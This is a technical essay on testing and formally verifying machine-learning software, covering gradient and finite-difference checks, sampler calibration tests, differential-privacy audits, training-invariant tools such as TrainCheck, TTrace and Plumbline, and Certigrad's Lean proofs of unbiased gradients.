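A gradient check compares the program's gradient with a finite difference. Moving one parameter at a time takes two evaluations of the loss per parameter, or two million for a model with a million parameters. A cheaper version moves all the parameters θ at once, by a small step h in a random direction v, and compares the result with the program's gradient g:

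$$\frac{f(\theta+hv)-f(\theta-hv)}{2h}\approx g\cdot v$$

Checking a computed gradient g against a finite-difference estimate along a random direction v takes two evaluations of the loss, whatever the model's size. If g is wrong by a vector e, the estimate and g·v differ by e·v, which is almost never zero for a random direction. But an error in only a few parameters may be tiny compared with g·v and disappear in the rounding error, so small parts of the model still need separate checks. If the program makes random choices, both evaluations must use the same seed.

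Testers also have to avoid points where the slope jumps. One example is in PyTorch's hardswish function, where the bug-finding tool TransFuzz found a wrong gradient. The function equals x(x + 3)/6 between −3 and 3, and x above 3, so its slope jumps from 1.5 to 1 at x = 3. The check measures 1.25 there, so it would reject a program that returned 1.5 or 1, although both are reasonable answers.

*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* lists nine types of silent library bug and classifies only wrong gradients as having a fully available general test oracle. That check compares the gradient with the program's own loss, which leaves a serious gap because the loss itself may be wrong. In Selsam and colleagues' example, a developer gets the sign of one term wrong, writing +½m² where the right formula has −½m². The program would pass the check because the term's gradient, +m, is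 the correct derivative of +½m².

### Comparing outputs with each other

When nobody knows the right output, testers can still use metamorphic testing, in which they change the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output and check for that effect. For instance, torchtest2 replaces one example in a batch and checks that the outputs for the others stay the same. Testers can also check that a × b equals b × a, a rule that a past bug in PyTorch's compiler violated.

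Such rules are useful only if they are true of the function under test. TransFuzz is a fuzzer, a tool that automatically generates large numbers of tests, and it bases them on 7,466 old PyTorch bug reports. When it applied the multiplication rule to `fmod`, which returns the remainder of a division, the test rejected correct code, because dividing 7 by 3 leaves 1 but dividing 3 by 7 leaves 3. TransFuzz caught this mistake in a later stage, which uses the language model to check whether the test would fail even if the function were correct.

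Differential testing compares a function's output with that of a second implementation, which serves as a pseudo-oracle. Many fuzzers compare PyTorch's results on a CPU with its results on a GPU, which requires no extra code. This comparison can't detect a mistake in code that both versions share, because both produce the same wrong result. It would have missed 30 of the 31 silent bugs that TransFuzz found.

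The figure of 30 out of 31 makes CPU–GPU comparison look weaker at catching numerical errors than it is. Seven of the bugs were misleading messages, and 14 were other kinds of unexpected behavior, such as several functions that set the random seed and misbehaved in compiled code. Earlier fuzzers had also used CPU–GPU comparison on PyTorch, so many of the bugs it can find had probably already been removed.

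### Programs that are random by design

Bayesian statistics relies heavily on programs whose correct output is a random number from the right distribution. A prior distribution describes which parameter values are plausible before any data arrive, and the posterior describes which are plausible afterwards. Most posteriors have no simple formula, so a program called a sampler draws random values from them. A faulty sampler also produces values that look reasonable.

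In *Getting it right*, Geweke (2004) introduced tests that don't require a known posterior, and used them to find and correct errors in two published articles. The tests compare two ways of generating parameters together with data. The first is to draw parameters from the prior and simulate data from them. The second is to run the sampler on some data to get new parameters, simulate new data from those, and repeat with the new data. If the sampler is correct, the parameters have the same distribution either way.

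Suppose the prior for a parameter μ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and a measurement y equals μ plus noise with variance 1. The posterior is normal with mean y/2 and variance 1/2. If a sampler mistakenly uses a variance of 1, the back-and-forth procedure gives μ a variance of 5/3 instead of 1. The mean of μ is still 0, so a tester will find the bug by comparing the averages of μ² but not by comparing the averages of μ.

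Geweke's procedure can be slow because each value of μ resembles the last. With n measurements, the correlation between successive values is n/(n + 1), so with 100 measurements, about 200 rounds provide as much information as one independent draw. The test also doesn't show where a bug is. *Testing MCMC code, part 2*, a guide from Princeton University's LIPS research group, therefore advises running the test only after the tests of individual functions pass.

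Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, avoid the back-and-forth. Their procedure repeats these steps many times:

1. Draw a parameter from the prior and simulate data from it.
2. Run the sampler on the data to get L draws.
3. Count how many of the draws are below the original parameter.

If the sampler is correct, the original parameter and the draws all come from the same distribution given the data. The original is then equally likely to land in any position among the draws, so every count from 0 to L is equally likely. If the sampler's draws are too spread out, the counts bunch in the middle, and if they are too narrow, the counts pile up at both ends. Correlated draws also make the counts pile up at the ends, so testers have to thin the draws first.

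Talts and colleagues show why one simulation with a known answer isn't enough. Suppose μ is 0 and the measurement is 2.1. The correct posterior has mean 1.05 and standard deviation 0.71, so the true value is 1.5 standard deviations away. If a bug sets both variances to 10, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is 2.2, so the true value is within half a standard deviation and the buggy code looks better. (They give the standard deviations as 0.5 and 5, but those are the variances.) Over many simulations, about 97% of the buggy program's counts would fall in the middle half of the range instead of 50%, so a few dozen simulations would be enough to expose the bug.

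A sampler that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior would pass this test, because the original parameter also came from the prior. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) examines how the choice of quantity to rank determines which errors the test can detect. Ranking the values by how probable they make the data would expose this sampler, since the original parameter would usually rank too high. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues note in *Posterior SBC* (2025) that the original procedure tests the sampler on data simulated from the prior, which may look quite unlike the user's data. Their version tests the sampler around the observed data instead.

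### A privacy claim that failed an audit

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one example in the training data can affect the trained model. Suppose an attacker tries to tell from a model whether its training data included a certain image. The true positive rate (TPR) is how often the attacker says yes when the image was there, and the false positive rate (FPR) is how often the attacker says yes when it wasn't. If training is (ε, δ)-differentially private, every attack must satisfy:

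$$\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}\le e^{\varepsilon}$$

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) tested a published training method with a claimed privacy guarantee of ε = 0.21 and δ = 0.00001 for a classifier of handwritten digits. They trained 100,000 models on the usual data and another 100,000 with one mislabelled image added. Their attack classified a model as trained with the image if its loss on that image was below 2.64. This correctly identified 4,922 of the models trained with the image and wrongly flagged 174 of the others. With 174 false positives, the claimed guarantee would allow only about 216 true positives. Even after a generous allowance for chance, ε had to be above 2.79.

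The method limits the size of each image's contribution to the gradient and then adds random noise in proportion to that limit. Because the loss was an average over a batch of 4,096 images, each contribution was already divided by 4,096 when the program applied the limit. The code divided by 4,096 again when it set the noise, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. With the right amount of noise, the model was significantly less accurate, so a developer comparing accuracy scores would have preferred the version with the bug.

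Tramèr and colleagues estimate that training 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one GPU, would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence. They also suggest a check that needs much less computation: testing whether the gradient for a batch is ever larger than the number of images times the largest contribution allowed for one image. The original code failed this check.

An audit can refute a privacy claim but can't confirm it, because another image or a better attack might reveal more. Some audits save computation by using only one training run, but *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) cites experiments in which their estimates for some algorithms seem to stay below the true value of ε.

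*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that removes most of the randomness from testing. The tool runs a program on two datasets that differ in one record. It saves the output of every step that adds noise in the first run and substitutes those outputs in the second. The rest of the program should then behave identically in both runs, and the inputs to the noisy steps should differ by no more than the program declares. In one demonstration, a program doubles a count of records but adds only enough noise for the original count. Adding one record changes the input by 2 when the declared limit is 1, so two runs are enough to reveal the bug.

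Cebere and colleagues found 13 privacy violations in 12 open-source libraries. They stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so there may be more. The basic version of their tool assumes the noise-adding functions are correct, but a slower version tests each one statistically.

### Rules learned from working programs

TrainCheck, a tool by Jiang and colleagues, checks training invariants, which are rules that must hold at every step of a correct run. Writing these rules by hand would be laborious because training libraries change so often, so TrainCheck infers them from working programs, such as official tutorials.

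It first records which library functions these programs call, in what order, and how the weights and gradients change. It then looks for rules that fit a few templates, such as two variables always having the same value, one event always happening during another, or certain calls always coming in a fixed order. One resulting rule is that every call to the optimizer's `step` function changes the weights.

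Most rules hold only in some circumstances. When TrainCheck compared weights on different GPUs in an example run, it found only one matching pair for every 38 that differed, because the software had split most of the weights among the GPUs. It then looked for a condition that separated the two groups and found that the matching weights were the ones marked as unsplit. This gave it the rule that BLOOM's training had broken, which is that unsplit weights must match across GPUs. A tool that kept only rules that usually hold would have dropped this one. In a recreation of the BLOOM bug, gradient clipping first took effect in the second step, and TrainCheck reported a violation in the third.

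Jiang and colleagues recreated 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one step of the faulty code first having an effect. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient size found only two. In ten of the 18 cases, the broken rules showed the exact cause. TrainCheck missed one error that stopped training early because the program had miscounted the total number of steps, and another that corrupted the saved copy of the model. Both involved variables that it doesn't record.

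TrainCheck also helped diagnose six new bugs in popular libraries. Jiang and colleagues used it on open GitHub issues, where users had already reported strange behaviour that nobody could explain, rather than on code that seemed healthy.

In tests on 63 programs without known bugs, TrainCheck's false positive rate was below 2% when it had learned its rules from five or six similar programs. With fewer or less similar examples, developers have more false alarms to sort through. In one diagnosis, TrainCheck had learned its rules from a single tutorial, and 48 of the 100 violations it reported were irrelevant. It reported 26 of those 48 because the program never called a function that the tutorial used but this model didn't need.

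Jiang and colleagues explain their results by claiming that "non-determinism is an artifact of checking at too high of a level". Their evidence supports this for rules about equality and order. For example, TrainCheck would flag a difference of 0.00000001 between two copies of a weight. The claim doesn't extend to numbers that correct programs round differently. To save space, TrainCheck stores only a short code, or hash, for each array of numbers, so it can detect that two arrays differ but not by how much.

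### Comparing many GPUs with one

TTrace is designed to compare numbers that should agree only approximately, such as those from a program that splits a model across many GPUs and a simpler program that runs the same model on one GPU.

The array pieces on different GPUs don't correspond directly to anything in the single-GPU program, so TTrace reassembles them. Developers write short notes on how the software splits each array, and TTrace uses these to put every piece in its place. Gaps, overlaps or differences between copies can reveal a bug at this stage. TTrace then compares the full arrays, including each layer's outputs, the gradients and the updated weights, with those from the single-GPU program.

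Jiang, Fu and colleagues needed to know how much rounding error to allow, since it builds up from layer to layer. They prove that if no layer greatly amplifies small changes in its input, the relative error in the output after L layers grows at most in proportion to L:

$$\text{expected relative error}\approx O(L\,\varepsilon_{\text{mch}})$$

Here ε_mch is the relative rounding error of the number format. The bound for gradients is weaker because it contains a factor that can multiply at every layer. Over 128 layers, the error grows at most 3.6-fold if the factor is 1.01, but could grow 500-fold if it is 1.05. TTrace uses measured tolerances instead of these bounds. For models with up to 128 layers, the measured error stayed close to the rounding error of bf16.

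An early mistake can make every later layer look wrong. To locate the mistake, TTrace replaces the input to each part of the model with the same new values in both programs, so errors can't spread from one part to the next.

The tool detected all 11 known bugs that Jiang, Fu and colleagues recreated in Nvidia's training software, and three new ones in its latest versions, which Nvidia confirmed. In six of the 14 cases, the GPUs exchanged the wrong data or none at all. The main practical limit is that the reference program has to fit on one device. Developers of a very large model therefore have to test a smaller version, and could miss a bug that appears only at full size.

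### Checking every stage of a run

Plumbline, the system that Amazon engineers use to check training software, compares each stage of a run with a trusted reference. For the gradient, the reference is usually the code published with the model, which runs in fp32 on a CPU. Plumbline trains the first few layers for one step and calculates the relative error for each group of parameters, such as the attention layers:

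$$s=\frac{\lVert g-g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

It then measures two noise floors. F₁ is the difference between two runs of the same standard training program, and F₂ is the difference between the reference in bf16 and in fp32. A group fails if s is more than four times the larger of the two.

Wen and colleagues examined this limit, four times the noise floor, on three models in three frameworks. With the standard settings and no known defect, the error never exceeded 3.44 times the floor, so the limit caused no false alarms in those runs. In defective steps that failed, the error was at least 4.35 times the floor. That minimum includes only steps that exceeded the limit, so it doesn't show how many defective steps stayed below it.

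Some bugs caused large errors. When the training software split DeepSeek-V4-Flash across eight GPUs, it added up the GPUs' contributions twice, so certain weights received eight times their correct gradient, but the loss still fell.

Most of Plumbline's other checks require an exact match. Before loading a model, it fills every weight with "not a number", so any weight the software fails to load is obvious. To test saving, it trains the model for one step with a learning rate of zero and checks that the saved weights are identical to the originals. When a check needs a tolerance that might hide a certain fault, Plumbline plants that fault in a copy of the data and accepts the check only if it detects the fault.

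In one of the silent problems, a run stored and updated its weights in bf16 with a learning rate of 0.000005. In a sample of weights that a step should have changed, 92% stayed the same, while the loss looked normal. A rough calculation gives a similar result. A typical Adam update is about the size of the learning rate, so here it could change only weights smaller than about 0.002. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, a common starting value, only about 8% are that small.

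The swapped rows and columns in gpt-oss-20b show how much more a test can catch when it compares a result with the correct value. The run's starting loss was 17.08, well above the 12.2 that the model would have scored by giving equal probability to each of its roughly 200,000 tokens. But the whole-run checks tested only whether training was stable, and shape checks could not catch the swap because the matrices were square. Plumbline's AI agent noticed the mistake while reading the conversion code, and the gradient comparison confirmed it.

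Plumbline's checks on separate stages were the first to reveal 29 of the 32 silent problems. Testing whole runs was still worthwhile because it was the first to reveal 20 problems that were not silent, including out-of-memory crashes and GPU deadlocks.

### Errors that remain out of reach

Passing tests provide little evidence about rare failures. If a function gives wrong results for a fraction p of inputs, it passes n random tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After 1,000 passes, a tester can be 95% confident only that p is below about 0.3%. Random inputs may also miss the conditions that cause failures, such as the particular batch sizes that triggered the compiler bug in Anthropic's servers.

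The number of possible settings is an even bigger obstacle. Twenty on/off settings have more than a million combinations, but changing one setting at a time tests only 21 of them. Plumbline mostly changes one setting at a time and adds a few combinations. One of the new bugs that TTrace found appeared only when the software combined two particular ways of splitting the work.

A comparison also misses any error that the reference shares. Several training libraries had the same faulty formula for gradient accumulation, so comparing one with another could have shown perfect agreement. Similarly, TrainCheck could turn a mistake into a rule if all its example programs shared it. Independent references avoid this problem, but they don't always exist. Wen and colleagues had no suitable reference for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so Plumbline gave no verdict on its layer gradients.

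Finally, tests with tolerances can miss small errors. If the noise floor is 1%, Plumbline accepts a relative error of up to 4% in a group's gradient. A bug that sets some gradients to zero would pass if those gradients contributed less than 0.16% of the group's sum of squared gradients, even though the affected weights would no longer be trained. More precise arithmetic would lower the noise floor, but Jiang, Fu and colleagues note that widely used GPU kernels such as FlashAttention work only in low-precision formats. Developers would have to replace those kernels to run the test in fp32, so the test would no longer check them.

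## Certigrad: proving that a program's gradients are correct

In 2017 Selsam and colleagues built Certigrad, a machine learning system, and proved that its gradients are correct on average over its random draws for every model that meets a list of stated conditions. They wrote the program, specification and proof in Lean, then a new proof assistant, and described the work as the first use of formal proofs in developing a machine learning system.

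### A small example: the derivative of softplus

Selsam and colleagues introduce their method with softplus, a smooth function that turns any number into a positive one:

$$\text{softplus}(x)=\log(1+e^x)$$

Suppose a developer programs the derivative of the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), as 1/(1 + eˣ) instead of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A test at x = 0 passes because both formulas give ½ there. At x = 0.01 the program returns 0.4975 instead of 0.5025, a difference not much larger than the gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers. At x = 5 it returns 0.0067 instead of 0.9933, which is 148 times too small.

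The wrong and correct derivatives are both always positive. If a parameter affects the loss only through this softplus, training still moves it in the right direction but at the wrong speed, so the loss can keep falling.

In Lean, the developer first writes the specification: for every real number x, the program's output equals the derivative of softplus at x. The developer then types tactics, which are commands that replace the current goal with simpler ones, and Lean displays what remains to be proved after each. The example takes four:

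1. Unfold the specification, so that the goal becomes an equation that must hold for all x.
2. Fix an arbitrary x. The proof may assume nothing about it, so whatever follows holds for every x.
3. Replace the names of the two functions with their definitions.
4. Simplify the derivative with the known rules for logarithms, exponentials, sums, constants and x itself.

Lean then displays this goal:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^x}=\frac{e^x}{1+e^x}$$

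The two sides are equal only if eˣ = 1, which means x = 0, the one input that the quick test used. The developer therefore can't prove that they are equal for every x. But the right-hand side is the formula that the program should have contained, because it came from applying the rules of calculus to softplus and doesn't depend on the developer's guess. After the developer copies it into the program, the same tactics complete the proof. For x = π, the corrected program returns 0.958576 in floating-point arithmetic, while the faulty one would return about 0.041.

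The developer could have started the proof before writing any formula. Shahin (2026), in *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean*, has since automated this for functions of one variable. The command produces the derivative, the conditions under which it is valid and a proof that Lean's kernel checks. It succeeded on all 500 randomly generated test functions, with a median time of 0.18 seconds. For softplus, the only condition would be that 1 + eˣ is not zero, which is true for every x.

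A developer writing a specification in Lean must also decide what gradient notation means. On paper, ∇f(g(θ)) could mean the derivative of f, evaluated at g(θ), or the derivative of the combined function f(g(θ)). If f squares its input and g multiplies its input by 3, the first is 6θ and the second is 18θ. Lean has a different expression for each, so a programmer implementing the specification can't mistake one for the other.

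### Models that make random choices

Certigrad's users describe a model as a stochastic computation graph, a format from *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015). Its nodes are joined by one-way arrows that never form a loop. An input node holds a value from outside, such as a parameter or an image. A deterministic node computes a fixed function of the nodes that point to it. A stochastic node draws a random value from a distribution determined by the nodes that point to it. In Certigrad, every leaf (a node with no arrows leaving it) is a cost. The loss is the expected value of the sum of these costs, meaning the average of that sum over all the random draws.

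A small graph has a parameter θ, a stochastic node x drawn from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, and a cost of x². The expected cost is θ² + 1, so its gradient is 2θ. But a training program has to estimate this gradient from only one or a few draws of x.

Ordinary backpropagation multiplies derivatives along the arrows, from the cost back to the parameter. It can't pass through a random draw, because the number that comes out has no derivative until someone specifies how it depends on θ. There are two standard solutions. The pathwise method writes x as θ + ε, where ε is a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0, and differentiates the cost as usual. The score-function method leaves the draw alone and multiplies the cost by the derivative of the log of its probability density:

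$$\text{pathwise: } 2(\theta+\varepsilon)\qquad\qquad \text{score function: } x^2\,(x-\theta)$$

Both methods average 2θ, but at θ = 1 the variance is 4 for the pathwise method and 30 for the score function, so the score function needs 7.5 times as many draws for the same precision. But the score function works in more situations, including when the random value can only be a whole number or the loss has jumps. Schulman and colleagues gave a rule for combining the two methods in any graph, which requires only a small change to ordinary backpropagation.

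These programs are awkward to test. If θ = 1 and ε = 0.5, a finite-difference check with a fixed seed gives a slope of 3. The score-function estimator gives 1.125 for the same draw, so the check would reject a correct estimator. The tester has to compare averages instead. At θ = 1, a bias of 1% would reach three standard errors only after about 675,000 draws.

### The theorem

The specification of Certigrad's backpropagation is one equation:

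$$\mathbb{E}_{g,\theta}\left[\text{bprop}(g,\theta,X_{1:n})\right]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{g,\theta}\left[\text{cost}(g,X_{1:n})\right]$$

Here g is the graph, θ is the parameter, and X₁ to Xₙ are the values at the graph's n nodes in one run. The function cost adds up the values at the leaves, and bprop is the backpropagation program, which uses values from only that run. The left side is the program's average output over all possible runs, and the right side is the true gradient of the loss. In the x² example, both sides must equal 2θ. This version is for one parameter and single numbers, but Certigrad's actual theorem covers many parameters and arrays of any shape.

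The equation rules out systematic error but doesn't limit noise. For example, a program that returns a thousand times the correct gradient with probability 1/1000, and zero otherwise, meets the specification because its average is exactly right, but it would be nearly useless for training.

### One definition, read in two ways

The specification describes averages over infinitely many runs, but the program draws individual samples. Usually, a researcher works out the average on paper and a programmer writes the sampling code separately, so the two can differ without anyone noticing. Selsam and colleagues instead wrote each random procedure once, in a form that Lean can interpret in two ways. The proofs use the first interpretation, which takes any function and gives its expected value. Training uses the second, which takes a random number generator and produces a sample.

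They built every random procedure from three pieces, with both interpretations fixed for each:

| Piece | Expected value of f | What happens when it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Draw from a basic distribution with density p | ∫ p(x) f(x) dx | Call that distribution's sampler |
| Return a fixed value x | f(x) | Return x |
| Run one procedure, then another that uses its result | Average over the second procedure, then over the first | Run the first, then pass its result and the updated generator to the second |

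The x² example uses all three. The program draws x, then returns x². Its expected value is an integral equal to θ² + 1. A single run might draw 1.3 and return 1.69. If a developer edits the procedure, for example by changing the variance, the integral changes and any proof that depended on the old variance stops working.

The two interpretations match because of how these definitions are written, not because of a theorem, so people still have to read the right-hand column of the table carefully. If its last entry passed on the old generator instead of the updated one, two successive draws from a standard normal distribution would be identical, and their sum would have a variance of 4 instead of 2. The proofs would still be valid because they use only the middle column. To save work, Selsam and colleagues also took the normal distribution's sampler as given, although they could in principle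 have built it from uniform random numbers. Statistical tests of the sampler would cover this gap.

### Writing the program by way of the proof

Selsam and colleagues started the proof as soon as they had drafted the specification, before they had a working program. Their first version of backpropagation was a placeholder that always returned zero. Zero is correct for a graph with no nodes, but for other graphs the proof gets stuck at a goal that the program doesn't meet.

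The developers used those goals to guide the programming. When the proof required induction on a data structure, which means proving a fact for a small structure and then for one a step larger, they wrote the program to process that structure in the same way. When a branch of the program had to return something with a particular average, they worked backwards from the average to the code.

The x² example shows how this works. Let p(x; θ) be the density of x. The required average is the derivative of the expected cost:

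$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\int p(x;\theta)\,x^2\,dx=\int \frac{\partial p(x;\theta)}{\partial\theta}\,x^2\,dx=\int p(x;\theta)\left[x^2\,\frac{\partial\log p(x;\theta)}{\partial\theta}\right]dx$$

The last integral is the average of the expression in brackets when x comes from p. The program already draws x from p, so it only has to return the bracketed expression, which is the score-function estimate.

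For simplicity, this first version computed the gradient for one parameter at a time and stored no intermediate results. Such a program is easy to reason about but can be extremely slow. Suppose a parameter reaches the cost through 20 links in a row, with two routes at each link. There are then about a million paths from the parameter to the cost, and a program that follows each path separately repeats most of its work.

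After proving the simple version correct, Selsam and colleagues wrote a faster one that handles all the parameters together and stores each intermediate result for reuse (memoisation). They then proved that the two versions always give the same output. This second proof didn't need probability or calculus, because two programs with equal outputs have equal averages.

Certigrad's developers wrote the code for the fast version first, then used the proof to debug it. Although the code was short and simple, the proof exposed two errors, one conceptual and one syntactic, and made clear how to fix them. The developers' account doesn't describe the errors further.

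Selsam and colleagues also left most of the supporting lemmas until after the main proof. A few lemmas needed extra conditions, but proving them revealed no more errors in the code. To save effort, the first draft had also left some conditions out of the mathematical axioms. Restoring them later added conditions to the theorem but required no changes to the program. Selsam and colleagues conclude that they had removed every bug well before the proof was complete, and that developers who lack the resources for a full proof could still benefit from a partial one.

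### Conditions that the proof forced into the open

As first written, the specification was false, because some graphs don't satisfy the equation. Selsam and colleagues discovered this when the proof got stuck at steps that no change to the program could fix. The final theorem has the same equation but requires it only for graphs that meet these conditions:

| Condition | What could go wrong without it |
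|---|---|
| Every node has its own name | The program looks up a value by name and gets another node's value |
| Every leaf holds a single number | The leaves don't add up to a single loss |
| Certain nodes are differentiable, whatever the random draws | A jump affects the true gradient but not the estimate |
| Every expected value in the theorem exists | The loss is infinite, so it has no gradient |
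| The derivative can move inside each integral | The average of the derivatives differs from the derivative of the average |

The first two are rules for building a graph, and a program can easily check them. Whether the expected values exist is less obvious, because every run can look normal. If z comes from a standard normal distribution and the cost is exp(z²), each draw gives a finite cost, but the expected cost is infinite.

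The differentiability condition excludes a kind of error that more sampling can't reveal. *Fast and Correct Gradient-Based Optimisation for Probabilistic Programming via Smoothing* (2023) gives an example, simplified from a counterexample in *Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models* (2018). The program draws s from a standard normal distribution. The objective to maximise is −θ²/2, plus 1 whenever s is at least −θ.

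A larger θ makes the bonus of 1 more likely, so the true gradient is −θ plus the normal density at θ. But the bonus is constant on each side of the jump, so differentiating a single run gives only −θ. At θ = 0 the computed gradient is zero and training stops, although the true gradient is about 0.40 and the best value of θ is about 0.37. Every run gives the same wrong gradient. The 2018 paper constructs an unbiased estimate for models with such jumps.

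Certigrad requires certain nodes to be differentiable for every possible random draw, which is sometimes stricter than necessary. Taken literally, this excludes ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, when it acts on a random value, because its slope jumps at zero. But Schulman and colleagues note that the pathwise method needs only a continuous function that is differentiable almost everywhere, and ReLU is one. A model that fails one of Certigrad's conditions may therefore still get correct gradients, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them.

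Moving a derivative inside an integral is the first step in the x² calculation above, and most people take it without comment. Schulman and colleagues take the same step in their proof on paper. They give differentiability as the only requirement for it, although they refer readers to a textbook for the technical conditions. Differentiability isn't enough. Suppose z comes from the exponential distribution with mean 1, which has density e⁻ᶻ for positive z, and the cost is:

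$$c(\theta,z)=\theta^3\,e^{(1-\theta^2)z}$$

This cost is smooth everywhere and its average is exactly θ, so the true gradient is always 1. But at θ = 0 the derivative of the cost is zero for every z, so the program would return zero on every run. This happens because, when θ is close to zero, nearly all of the average comes from huge values of z that almost never occur. No sensible developer would choose this cost, and even here the estimate is wrong only at θ = 0. Selsam and colleagues say that machine learning models almost always satisfy conditions like the one this cost violates, and that most developers ignore such conditions. So for someone using Certigrad to train an ordinary model, the conditions on names and leaves are probably more useful than the ones on integrals.

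A theorem whose conditions can't be satisfied is true but useless. Shahin found an example among the 500 test functions. The function contained the factor 84 + (−84), and the theorem about its derivative required a product containing that factor to be nonzero. The proof was valid, but because the factor is always zero, it applied to no value of x.

Certigrad's users can rule this out by proving that their model meets the conditions. Selsam and colleagues wrote a tactic that attempts this proof automatically. Some of the conditions are undecidable, so no tactic can succeed for every model. But most models meet the conditions for simple reasons, and the tactic succeeded on the model the researchers later trained.

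### Two verified optimisations

That model was a variational autoencoder, from Kingma and Welling's *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). An encoder network turns an image into a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number z in a short code. The program draws each z from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and a decoder network reconstructs the image from the code. Training maximises a score for the reconstruction minus a penalty, the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of z is from a standard normal distribution.

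A straightforward graph estimates the penalty from the random draw. Certigrad includes an optimisation that replaces the estimate with an exact formula. If q is the density of z and p is the standard normal density, the penalty is the average of log q(z) − log p(z). Each half has a closed form:

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(z)]=-\tfrac12\log 2\pi-\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\log q(z)]=-\tfrac12\log 2\pi-\tfrac12(1+\log\sigma^2)$$

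The first formula contains the μ² whose sign the developer in the earlier Gaussian example got wrong. Subtracting the second formula from the first gives the term that training adds to the objective:

$$-\text{KL}=\tfrac12\left(1+\log\sigma^2-\mu^2-\sigma^2\right)$$

The exact formula removes a lot of noise. If the draw is z = μ + σε, with ε drawn from a standard normal distribution, the derivative of the sampled term with respect to μ is −(μ + σε), while the exact formula gives −μ. With μ = 0.1 and σ = 1, the sampled derivative has a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, so a single draw gives the correct sign only 54% of the time.

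The other optimisation, reparameterisation, replaces the node that draws from a normal distribution with three nodes, which draw ε from a standard normal distribution, multiply it by σ and add μ. The random draw no longer depends on the parameters, so Certigrad can use the pathwise method instead of the score function. Kingma and Welling rejected the score function for their purposes because of its very high variance. With reparameterisation and batches of 100 images, they found that one draw per image was enough.

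For both optimisations, Selsam and colleagues proved that the new graph has the same expected loss as the old one. For reparameterisation, this depends on an equality between two integrals:

$$\int \mathcal{N}(z;\mu,\sigma^2)\,f(z)\,dz=\int \mathcal{N}(\varepsilon;0,1)\,f(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

Suppose a developer multiplied ε by the variance σ² instead of the standard deviation. With σ = 0.5, the code numbers would have a standard deviation of 0.25. The model would still train, and the encoder could partly compensate by producing a larger σ. But the two integrals would no longer be equal, so the proof would fail.

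Developers need to prove each optimisation correct only once. A user can then write the simple graph, and Certigrad derives the faster-learning one, which the existing proof already covers. The proofs don't show that the new graph has less noise, however, so developers still rely on calculations like the one above and on experience for that.

### Training on handwritten digits

Selsam and colleagues applied the two optimisations to a simple variational autoencoder with a two-layer encoder and a two-layer decoder. They used their tactic to prove that the model met the theorem's conditions, then trained it on the MNIST digits with the Adam optimiser. They also trained the same model with Adam in TensorFlow, running both programs on two CPU cores. The loss fell at the same rate in both, and Certigrad took 7% longer for each pass through the data.

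The proof adds nothing to the running time, because Lean checks it once during development. Most of the training time is spent multiplying matrices, and for that Certigrad calls Eigen, a fast library that the proof doesn't cover. The experiment shows that a verified program can be fast enough to use on a small model with ordinary processors, but not how Certigrad would compare on GPUs, where TensorFlow has much more specialised code. The matching loss curves add little to the proof as evidence that the gradients are right, since loss curves can look normal despite a bug. They are more useful as a check on the parts outside the proof, because a serious fault in the matrix library or the optimizer would probably have made the two curves differ.

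### Whether a proof exposes every error

Selsam and colleagues claim that proving the theorem "exposes all implementation errors", because a program with a mistake could not be proved correct. This is true of errors that violate the theorem, such as a wrong average on even one graph that meets the conditions, as long as the axioms are consistent.

Certigrad's theorems cover the output of backpropagation and the graph optimisations, but not the optimizer or the loop around it. A training program can therefore contain implementation errors even though the theorems hold. One example is a training loop that never clears its old gradients, so it adds up correct gradients and makes a wrong update. Another is the DeepSpeed bug that discarded most of each batch's gradients after computing them. A third is describing the wrong model, for instance by giving a loss term the wrong sign, in which case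 Certigrad will compute unbiased gradients of the wrong loss.

The guarantee also depends on the axioms, because Selsam and colleagues assumed standard facts about integrals and gradients instead of proving them, as *Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization* (2020) notes. Small projects still do this. In *Theorem Proving for Machine Learning*, a forum thread that GasStationManager started in 2026, Eric Vergo describes a network written in Lean that classifies MNIST digits with about 93% accuracy. Its three theorems about gradients rest on seven axioms and, like Certigrad's, apply to real numbers, not to the floating-point numbers the program uses.

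A proof that gets stuck isn't always a sign of a bug in the code. The developer may have left a condition out of the specification, may need another lemma, or may not have found the right argument. Certigrad's specification lacked all five conditions in the table above, while the proof of the fast version exposed two errors in the code. These numbers don't fairly compare how often each kind of mistake occurs, because the simple version was developed from the proof and any false starts there weren't counted. But they suggest that people who use this method should expect to spend much of their time correcting the specification.

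The project had no control group, so it can't show that proofs find more bugs than careful testing does. Once the simple version existed, a tester could have run both versions on thousands of random graphs with the same random draws and compared the outputs exactly. That might have exposed both errors within minutes, but there is no way to tell without a description of the errors. A fair trial would have several teams build the same system, some with proofs and some with tests, and then have outsiders search all the programs for bugs.

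Selsam and colleagues also report, without a comparison, that the method substantially increased their workload but made the work less mentally demanding, because they no longer had to keep in mind how all the parts fitted together. This is the impression of three experts working on a project they designed, and other developers might find the proofs harder than debugging. The theorem doesn't depend on such impressions, since Lean can recheck its proof at any time, and that one proof covers infinitely many graphs.

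## Proving that a large-scale implementation matches its reference model

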